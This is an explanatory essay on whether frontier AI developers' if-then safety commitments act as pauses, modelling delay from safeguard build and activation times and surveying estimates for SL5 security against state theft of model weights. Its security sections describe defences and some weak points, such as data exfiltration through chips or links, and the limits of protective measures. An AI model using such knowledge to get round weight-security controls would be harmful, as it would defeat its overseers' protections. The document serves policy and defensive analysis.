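# Do safeguards that take years to build act as a pause on AI development?

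## When does a safety requirement act as a pause?

Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own safety rules, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework". In each, the company describes a dangerous ability that its models do not yet have, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, and promises to have certain protections in place before it continues work on any model that gains that ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started turning some of the practices into law.

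A safety requirement doesn't slow a company down if the protections are ready to switch on when the ability that calls for them appears. If the company still needs three years to build them, it has to stop for three years to keep its promise.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a rule that required security it did not yet have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the label AI R&D-5 for any model able to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Roughly, that means a model that makes AI itself improve much faster, as one that could automate AI research might. For such a model, Anthropic required, at a minimum, security that would stop state-level attackers from stealing it. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which the company was putting into use that May, expressly excluded protection against state programmes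 that single out Anthropic as a target. Protection against state-level attackers was left to ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. If a model had reached AI R&D-5 in June, Anthropic had promised not to develop it further without that security, and would have had no way to meet the condition for continuing.

AI R&D-5 is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer names in advance as the point where a model needs stronger safeguards. The requirement applies once the developer or a regulator decides that a model has reached the threshold, and that moment is called the trigger. An if-then commitment is a rule of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before work continues."

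Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic (2023) estimated in the first version of its policy that this would almost certainly cost less than 1% of the original training cost. A safeguard's lead time is the time from starting work on it to having it in operation. In the same document, Anthropic's early guess was that security that would make theft prohibitively costly even for states would require "multiple years of advance planning" and security research that nobody had yet done.

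Developers cannot directly measure whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers a safety requirement. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI applied a similar test in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a model named Astra. Developers may also design their tests to give warning before a model reaches the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for tests that would give warning when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the level that worried it, so that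 training could continue during testing without passing that level. A developer with such tests would stop while its newest model was, by its own estimate, still slightly short of dangerous. But by October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that its techniques could not predict this margin with confidence, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

### What a missing safeguard holds back

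A rule can stop a developer from releasing a model, using it internally, or training more models like it. The downsides of these restrictions differ a good deal, and people who argue about whether safety policies amount to a pause often have different restrictions in mind.

A ban on release costs a company revenue, but its researchers can keep working with the model and training its successor. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires models at the lower of its two thresholds, "High" capability, to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Models at the higher threshold, "Critical" capability, also need them during development.

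A safety requirement is stricter if it covers internal use as well as release. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), in which the nonprofit METR set out the general idea, considers a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. If the developer cannot reliably prevent the model from giving that help, it has to withhold the model from its own staff as well as from customers. For a model valuable mainly for speeding up AI research, a ban on internal use would probably constrain the developer more than a ban on release, since the model would do most of that research in the developer's own laboratory.

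A ban on further training is a pause in the ordinary sense, and it usually results from weak security. Withholding a model from users prevents them from misusing it but doesn't prevent theft. Anthropic's first policy therefore separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one, and made further training depend only on the containment measures. Under the 2025 version, training could likewise continue once the ASL-3 security standard was in place, even if the ASL-3 protections against misuse were unfinished. A company with excellent defences against misuse could still be unable to train because its defences against theft were mediocre, and security against states is among the slowest safeguards to build.

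Anthropic softened the training gate by allowing quicker substitutes for ASL-3 safeguards it could not put in place at once. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve a substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no substitute was adequate, the company would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Meanwhile, it would not train any equally or more capable model until it met the security standard. Anthropic thought the harsher steps would rarely be necessary. But it wrote these provisions for ASL-3, where the attackers are mostly non-state groups such as criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. A quick substitute for security against a determined state is much harder to imagine.

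### The 2023 policies

In September 2023, METR, an organization then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its account of responsible scaling policies. METR defined such a policy as one that sets out how much capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until the protections improve. METR meant this to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, developers would "halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities" and continue in the others.

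The document also discussed a case almost identical to the opening one, a model that could automate AI research. METR wrote that adequate protection for such a model might depend on advances in the basic science of AI safety and information security, and that nobody could say when those would come. A policy might commit its author to an "indefinite pause" until those advances came.

A week before METR's text appeared, Anthropic had become the first company to adopt such a policy. In its public announcement Anthropic wrote that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to comply with the safety procedures. The policy itself was less coy. It stated in bold type a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in that situation, and it had a procedure to match:

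- If a test went off and the security measures for the next level already existed, Anthropic would make sure they were active and continue training.
- If the measures did not exist, it would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. A false alarm meant writing better tests. A real one meant no more training until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place.
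- If the model had already overshot the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

The same rule could therefore cause no delay or stop the company for years, depending on what safeguards it had already built. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause, which suggests that it took the possibility of a literal pause seriously. It presented the arrangement as an incentive too, since solving the safety problem would "unlock further scaling". Researchers could use models from the level already cleared to help develop the safeguards for the next.

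Both texts allowed exceptions. METR proposed one, since named the escape clause, that would let a developer keep scaling if it thought its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower, as the company could imagine loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

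### Is blocked scaling the purpose or the threat?

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who helped draft its responsible scaling policy, argued in 2023 that such policies were "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and would do better to campaign to make that condition part of the policy. Someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop. Hubinger thought a permanent stop was unrealistic at the time, but that the most likely way to get one would be the same kind of policy with requirements that are practically impossible to meet.

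He also thought the conditional version would be easier to win, because companies and governments give up hypothetical future gains more readily than present ones. People who doubt that any model will show a dangerous ability also have little reason to oppose a limit that applies only once one does. In his hopeful scenario, voluntary policies would come first, and governments would then turn them into binding regulation. Eventually some developer would approach a model capable of taking control from humans. If the developer didn't understand the model's inner workings well enough to show that it was safe, it would be blocked from scaling further until it did. The block would force money and people out of scaling and into research on understanding models. In this account, a rule that developers can drop when it becomes expensive fails because it doesn't force that shift.

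The weak point is the condition for resuming. Hubinger held that careful testing could already establish what a model can do, but that nobody could yet test what a highly capable model would choose to do. He wanted policies to say explicitly that this second test was still missing and leave it for later research to supply. Until then, nobody can state the condition for ending the pause, so it is hard to tell apart from the open-ended stop he considered unrealistic.

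Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea, understood its purpose differently. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. He joined its staff full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy that took effect in February 2026. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he proposed if-then commitments for companies and governments that wanted to prepare for catastrophic risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology". A developer that expects its models to cross a threshold in a certain number of years can staff its security and safety teams to be ready by then. The commitment still includes delay, but only "if needed" to get the protections in place in time.

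Looking back in 2026, Karnofsky listed his three original goals for the policies. The first was for them to act as forcing functions, public goals that make an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. The second was to try out practices that regulators could later require, and the third was to help build a common understanding of the risks and remedies. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He thought it just possible that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but the other aims did not depend on it. He thought a forcing function could work through embarrassment, because a company that has said publicly what safety requires will try hard not to be seen falling short.

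Karnofsky gave this account while defending Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, and what people wrote in 2023 only partly supports it. METR clearly expected development to halt in some cases. Karnofsky wrote that year that wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions would be extremely valuable, and that if everyone shared his views the world would pause at once. But he had in mind a pause that governments enforced on everyone, and METR had already considered, in its escape clause, the case of a company that stops alone while others carry on. Karnofsky also concedes that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

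If a company can finish a safeguard in several months of hard work, it makes little difference whether Hubinger or Karnofsky is right, because the prospect of a block or of embarrassment would get it built. They disagree about safeguards that nobody can finish in time. Hubinger's argument requires the block to hold for as long as the work takes. Karnofsky opposes having a responsible company slow down alone when its competitors will not, and doubts that a target far out of reach motivates anyone. Both wanted governments to make such rules binding on every developer, which would make the disagreement much less important. It matters most if the trigger is reached before governments do so.

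If a developer in that position has prepared early, it can activate the safeguards and lose little or no time. Otherwise, it may stop work to build them, as OpenAI did with part of its work in August 2026. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A developer may also change the rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic has since been free to pause but not obliged to. Or a developer may avoid declaring that the trigger has been met, which need not be dishonest when the evidence is unclear. Also in February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold below AI R&D-5, but acknowledged that ruling this out now took judgements "more subjective than we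 would like".

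## What decides how long the delay lasts?

When the trigger comes, a developer has to wait for any unfinished part of the safeguard. How long it waits depends on three quantities. Build time, B, is how long it takes to construct the slow parts, such as a hardened building or a new kind of chip. Activation time, A, is how long it takes to switch the safeguard on once those parts exist. The head start, S, is how long before the trigger the developer began building.

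If the developer switches the safeguard on only after the trigger, then

delay = max(0, B − S) + A

The term max(0, B − S) is the building work still left at the trigger, or zero if there is none. A developer may instead be willing to switch the safeguard on as soon as it has finished building, without waiting for the trigger. Then

delay = max(0, B + A − S)

As an illustration, suppose that B is 30 months and A is 6.

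| Head start (months) | Delay if switched on only after the trigger | Delay if switched on early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 36 | 6 | 0 |

Each month of head start shortens the delay by a month, up to the 30 months that construction takes here. A longer head start helps only if the developer is willing to activate the safeguard before the trigger. A developer that starts 36 months ahead but waits for the trigger will have a finished safeguard idle for six months, and will then be delayed six months while activating it.

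The six-month figure for activation is a target set by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security strategists. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest level on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and means protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The task force wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology gives the aim as three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Both figures are targets rather than measurements, because current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5.

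### The slowest part sets the build time

A developer can build most parts of a large safeguard at the same time, so B is the build time of the slowest part. Suppose secure chips take 30 months, a shielded building takes 18 and staff vetting takes 9. B is then 30 months, and paying to have the building finished in half the time would not change it. Faster chips would reduce B, but only to 18 months, because the building would then be the slowest part. If one part cannot start until another is finished, their times add up.

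Chips may be the slowest part of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want the processors that run AI models to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Chip makers have to design such features in before "tapeout", when a finished design goes to the factory, so AI companies need to give them their requirements while the design can still change. A company that does this too late would presumably have to wait for a later generation of chips, however much it was prepared to spend.

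Sometimes a developer can work around a part of a safeguard that is slow to build. On current chips, for example, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Chip makers could prevent this in hardware, or the AI company could allow only fixed bundles of operations that it had already checked. The second option needs no help from the chip maker but may be more complicated to implement.

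Other parts have no known build time. The draft standard calls for screening all incoming data for material designed to attack AI models, but Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable detection as an unsolved research problem. They ask companies to isolate the data, use the best methods available and invest in research. If a rule required detection that worked against a capable state, nobody could estimate B, and the formula would give no end date for the delay.

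B may also shrink while the developer waits. ailabwatch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work dramatically before anyone needs SL5. It suggests that companies start with work that AI won't speed up much and work that would let AI take over other security projects later. If that is right, starting a building a year early saves more time than starting a year early on software that an AI system could later write in a month.

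### How much warning a developer gets

A developer chooses when to start building but does not know when the trigger will come, so it learns S only when the trigger comes. An early-warning threshold can make S longer. The developer sets a lower level of ability at which it will start work on the safeguard, and a higher one at which the safeguard must be in place. S is then at least the time its models take to get from the lower level to the higher one.

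The time between the lower and upper thresholds may be short. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. That margin was meant to leave time for testing, but it can illustrate the scale of the problem. At illustrative growth rates of fourfold and tenfold a year, a developer would cross it in about 15 months and a little over nine months, respectively. With the 36-month lead time used above, a developer that began building at the warning would still face a delay of about 20 months at fourfold growth and 27 at tenfold. To get the full 36 months of warning at tenfold growth, it would have to set the lower threshold a thousandfold below the upper one.

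A model that far below the threshold might show no sign of the dangerous ability, and Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict even the sixfold margin. Faster AI progress also makes the problem worse, because models then cross any given margin sooner, while buildings and chips may take as long to produce as before. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a special effort, AI companies will likely reach the thresholds for automated AI research before anyone achieves SL5.

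A developer probably can't rely on its own tests to show when to start building a slow safeguard, so it would have to start based on a forecast.

### Gaps between models

A required safeguard delays a developer only if it is not ready when the developer wants to take the step that requires it. Suppose a rule forbids a developer to release its next model without a new safeguard, and the release is planned for ten weeks from now. A safeguard that takes eight weeks to build would not delay the release, but one that takes 26 weeks would delay it by 16 weeks.

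Release dates give a rough idea of how much slack developers have. The Claude dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and, for Fable 5.2, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 dates come from OpenAI's release notes, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

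| Model and successor | Release dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 24 November 2025, 5 February 2026 | 73 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 5 February, 16 April 2026 | 70 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 16 April, 28 May 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 28 May, 24 July 2026 | 57 days |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 9 June, 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
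| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 1 September, 9 November 2026 | 69 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 9 July, 3 September 2026 | 56 days |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 September, 17 November 2026 | 75 days |

All of these gaps are between six and twelve weeks. Google was slower with its largest models. It launched Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 (Constellation Research, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026), and five months later it had only hinted at Gemini 4 (Constellation Research, *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*, 2026). It released its smaller Flash models much faster, with three weeks between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026*, 2026).

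If a developer could build a new filter for dangerous requests in the six to twelve weeks between releases, the filter might not delay the next release at all. That gap does little to shorten the delay from a safeguard that takes years to build. At the pace of Anthropic and OpenAI, even the six months of activation in the worked example would span two to four releases, and the full 36 months would span 13 or more.

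These figures also overstate the slack when a rule stops training. Developers train and test the next model between releases, so a ban on training interrupts their work immediately, even if it ends well before the next release date. OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 was much shorter than the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but it could still have delayed any work that depended on what was halted. The slack under such a rule is the time until the next training run it would forbid, which developers rarely publish.

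A safeguard adds no delay if the developer finishes it while the release is held up for another reason. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview while it waited for US government approval, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US government sign off*. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days during a dispute with the government over use by foreign nationals.

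### Partial stops

The formula gives the length of a delay but not how much work stops during it. Suppose a developer normally releases a model every two months, and a rule that covers only release holds one back for six months. Training continues, so by the time the safeguard is ready, the developer may have two or three better models and can release the newest instead. Its customers have waited six months and it has lost six months of sales, but its research may be as far along as it would have been without the rule.

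A limited release reduces the loss further. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to its model Mythos Preview, because it considered no existing safeguard good enough for a general release. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards, to the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Most customers could not use Mythos Preview during that time, but the selected organisations did not have to wait, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to everyone in the meantime. If a limited release preserves a third of a model's value to the developer, the developer loses about as much from a six-month wait as from a complete stop of four months.

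Some rules allow this flexibility. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases the safeguards for each proposed deployment on how that deployment could lead to severe harm. A release to a few vetted security firms creates fewer ways to cause harm than a release to everyone, so it should need fewer safeguards and have a shorter B.

Interim measures can also shorten the delay under a rule that covers training. If a developer could isolate its weights on a separate network within two months, and the rule accepted this as a temporary substitute, the complete stop would last two months instead of 36, followed by 34 months of work under awkward conditions. But a developer that relied on this substitute to keep out a determined state would shorten the delay mainly by accepting the risk that the rule was meant to remove.

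### The cost of working under a safeguard

Building a safeguard early can remove the wait for it, but the safeguard still slows work for as long as it is on. The build time, by contrast, comes only once. After Anthropic had built the safeguards for Fable 5, it could release Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with the same kind of protection, without another wait to invent it.

The burden of operating at SL5 would fall largely on research. Under the draft standard, a company would keep its research network disconnected from all outside networks. Computers with direct access to the most sensitive models would sit in a further enclosure, where staff could not write and run code interactively and every program would have to pass tests and be digitally signed before it ran. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the protected areas at all times. Staff would move large amounts of data out of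 an enclosure on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption by letting researchers, and AI models doing research, run quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. But training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings all need the weights, so that work would stay inside the enclosures. The restrictions would therefore slow some safety research too. ailabwatch expects SL5 to be very burdensome, mainly because it would slow development, and thinks a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. It bases this on conversations with security specialists and gives no figure.

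The initial delay from a safeguard and the slowdown it causes afterwards need to be counted separately. Suppose a safeguard makes research 20% slower. After 30 months of working under it, a developer would be six months behind its original schedule, even if it had started early enough to avoid any initial delay. A developer that stopped for six months and then worked at full speed would be equally far behind. In general, a developer ends up D + cT behind, where D is the initial delay, c is the share of progress lost to the safeguard and T is the time spent working under it, and a head start reduces only D.

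The burden of operating a safeguard also explains why a developer might leave a finished one switched off. If the developer switches the safeguard on early and the trigger comes a year later than expected, it will have worked under the restrictions for a year longer than the rule required. The developer has to weigh that extra year against the six months of activation time it hoped to save, as part of deciding how early to prepare.

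Safeguards against misuse also impose burdens while they operate, but these fall more on customers and revenue. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that less capable models answer many questions about biology and cybersecurity in place of Fable. Organisations whose legitimate work suffers can apply for looser restrictions. By default, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately cautious and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards and reported substantially fewer false alarms. Further tuning could reduce this burden again. The burdens of SL5 look harder to reduce, because most come directly from keeping people and outside networks away from the weights.

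## How long do the required safeguards take to build?

The 30-month build time in the worked example was an assumption. No AI company has built SL5, so nobody has measured how long it takes. Published figures range from two to five years, but they cover different amounts of work, and some are goals rather than forecasts.

### RAND's five levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level for each. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

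| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Skilled individuals, capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking institutions | Agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
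| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

The same state could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the weights more. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. Anthropic's 2025 rule for AI R&D-5 called for protection against state-level attackers, which could mean SL4 or SL5. A company whose model could automate AI research would probably be a high-priority target for several states, and Thiergart and colleagues treat such a company as a primary user of SL5.

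Up to SL3, a company mostly needs to apply known methods thoroughly. It keeps the weights in a few closely monitored places, cuts the number of people who can reach them, and runs a programme to catch disloyal staff. At SL4, it has to assume that the attacker knows of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered. RAND therefore advised companies to protect the critical points with specialised hardware instead of relying on software or general-purpose hardware. For example, hardware can physically limit how fast data leaves the weight store, and a chip with confidential computing can keep the weights out of reach of the rest of the computer even while the model is running. RAND warned that companies might have to change how they set up their data centres.

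SL5 adds a completely isolated network, mathematical proof that key hardware behaves as specified, and software and hardware that the company makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. RAND wanted two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. But it had left out any measure that required novel research or might prove infeasible, so most of the missing parts were things that engineers knew how to approach but nobody had yet developed. The largest gap was in running a model for customers, because a company could lock stored weights on an isolated network but had no way that met SL5 to run the model for outside users.

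RAND generally recommended finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, because the cost rises steeply. It made an exception for a company that has to reach several levels within a few years. Such a company should identify the measures it cannot implement quickly and start them alongside the lower levels. Suppose SL3 takes 12 months, the additional work for SL4 takes 18 and the additional work for SL5 takes 30. The work would take five years in sequence, but two and a half if the company can do it all in parallel.

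### What makes each part slow

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard covers only the measures that companies have to plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues do not say how many months any single part takes, but they explain what delays each one.

**Buildings.** A company would build its secure areas to a version of the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, people enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and nothing inside may be wireless. Computers give off electromagnetic signals that a state can use to reconstruct data, so the rooms need shielding and their own power filtering. The racks that run the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding that cuts emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

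Builders should install as much of this shielding as is practical during construction, so a company needs to decide on SL5 before it finishes designing the building. The company and its contractors control most of the schedule, but the specification isn't final. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether the weights need their own rack, room or building. Government guidance is also unfinished. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for security gaps in AI data centres, was still an initial public draft in July. A company that starts now may have to rebuild parts later, but waiting for a final specification would use up its head start.

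Under the draft, the company's own security officer would certify the building. That avoids waiting for a government inspector, but Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. If regulators required government accreditation, the company would no longer control part of the schedule.

AI companies have the least control over the chips. The draft requires each accelerator, the type of processor that runs AI models, to have a "root of trust", a secret identity fixed in the hardware during manufacture that lets the chip prove what it is and what software it is running. The accelerator must also block the host computer from reading its memory, encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, refuse unsigned code and detect physical tampering.

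Current products have some of these features. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators can isolate their memory, but only by relying on a protected area of the host's main processor. Commercial designs also do not aim to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues expect the missing features to take years to develop, and they say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

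Progress since RAND's report has been slow. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step and feasible in the near term. RAND also recommended developing a sealed hardware module for running models without exposing their weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed to do. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. A ranking of priorities does not measure how much work remains, and several of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services. Still, these leaders are unlikely to have ranked the two items so high if companies could already buy them.

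The company can build most of the network safeguards itself. Hardware at the boundary of each enclosure that holds weights would cap the rate at which data could leave, even for a thief who had beaten every other defence. If a model took up two terabytes and the cap were one gigabyte a day, copying it out would take about five and a half years. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the results that researchers legitimately need to take out.

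A rate limiter is a fairly simple device, so the slow part is probably reorganising research around it. Researchers have to decide which work goes inside the enclosure and limit the data that leaves it, for example by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answer. Links between sites are harder to secure. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, but do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a top state. If none can, a company may need a single secure site large enough to train each model. The government has a stronger class of encryption device, but makes it available only to its own agencies and contractors.

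The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also go through interviews and reference checks. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Staffing one area around the clock would therefore take nine people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. A company has to recruit and vet them before it can start operating at SL5.

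Private vetting may also be too weak, because a company cannot investigate someone's background as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need classified contracts, access to government information or new legal authority. The timing would then depend on legislators and agencies. Speaking as co-leader of the task force in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said US clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign nationals in technical jobs that are hard to refill. She wanted a new system. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, suggests changing employment law, with the vetting rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

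**Suppliers.** Someone who alters a chip in the factory can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. The draft therefore has companies inspect important components by X-ray and other tests, screen the people who develop them, and use contracts to make suppliers meet security requirements and pass them on to their own suppliers. This work depends on firms several steps removed from the AI company. A private company can use the US government's programme of trusted chip factories only when working on a government contract. Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would solve part of the problem, but Thiergart said there was no time for that and companies would have to compensate with other controls.

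### Two years or five?

The longest estimate is second-hand. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish reported that RAND had suggested, in the 2023 interim version of its study, that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic and by then ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He said he was not well enough informed to judge the figure and hoped it was wrong. In the final report, RAND concluded only that some of the efforts toward SL5 "may require years to implement". The five-year figure was for research and development, so it may leave out some of the construction that would follow.

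Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has since proposed a national sprint lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate it across the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and build small prototypes that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

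Nevo does not promise to finish the large data centres within the two to three years. His minimum goal for hardware research is level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale that US agencies use. At that level, engineers have tested a component in realistic conditions, but nobody sells it yet. The two to three years also start only when the government launches the sprint, so the estimate is probably too optimistic for a company working alone.

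In May 2025 Thiergart said the SL5 Task Force wanted US companies to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. The task force's March 2026 draft gives the date as 2028 or 2029, so the target has not moved earlier and may have slipped by a year or more. Companies would then still need to activate SL5, which the task force hopes will take no more than six months. For a company that started from nothing when the draft appeared, the target implies a build time of 21 to 45 months, or a lead time of 27 to 51 months including activation.

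Counting five years from RAND's interim report or three years from Thiergart's talk gives 2028, in line with the task force's target. But these forecasts are not independent, because the task force uses RAND's definition of SL5 and some of the same people advised both groups, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. All three forecasts are also based on the assumption that the work would start promptly.

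AI companies may need SL5 by then. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. A company that began work in March 2026 and reached the trigger in January 2028 would have a head start of 21 months. If it activated SL5 only after the trigger, it would wait six months at the fast end of the task force's range and 30 months at the slow end.

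### A data centre that could start now

RAND has revised its verdict that SL5 is not possible, but only for running models that a company has already trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for this purpose and concludes that it can be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components as simple as possible so that they could prove mathematically that the components work as intended.

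This closes much of the gap that RAND identified in 2024. In May 2025 Thiergart still listed whether anyone could run a model at SL5 as an open question. But "today" means only that the technology exists. RAND recommends that detailed design and prototyping begin, so a company that wanted such a facility would still have to wait for someone to build it.

The design is also secure partly because it is inflexible. The software is fixed, few people can get in, and the facility has little connection to the outside. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. AI research, by contrast, requires people or models to change software constantly, and training a new model is a different job from running a finished one.

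A developer with such a facility could therefore store a dangerous model safely, and perhaps let a few government users work with it. But the developer would still have to stop developing the model's successor if the rule also covered training. Nevo similarly sees his prototypes as emergency shelter for a model whose developer discovers only after training it that it needs protection. The prototypes would shorten the wait to use a model much more than the wait to resume training.

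### Secrets outside the weights

A rule triggered by automated AI research might have to protect the methods behind a model as well as its weights, which would make the safeguard slower to build. Anyone who stole those methods could use them to train another model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better algorithms.

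Model weights are large and can stay in one place, but an important method may take up only a few lines of code, and a researcher can reveal it in conversation. A cap on outbound data does little to prevent such leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five further levels for protecting methods, each of which adds to the measures that protect weights against the same class of attacker. Their main principle is to divide up the research so that few people know all of it.

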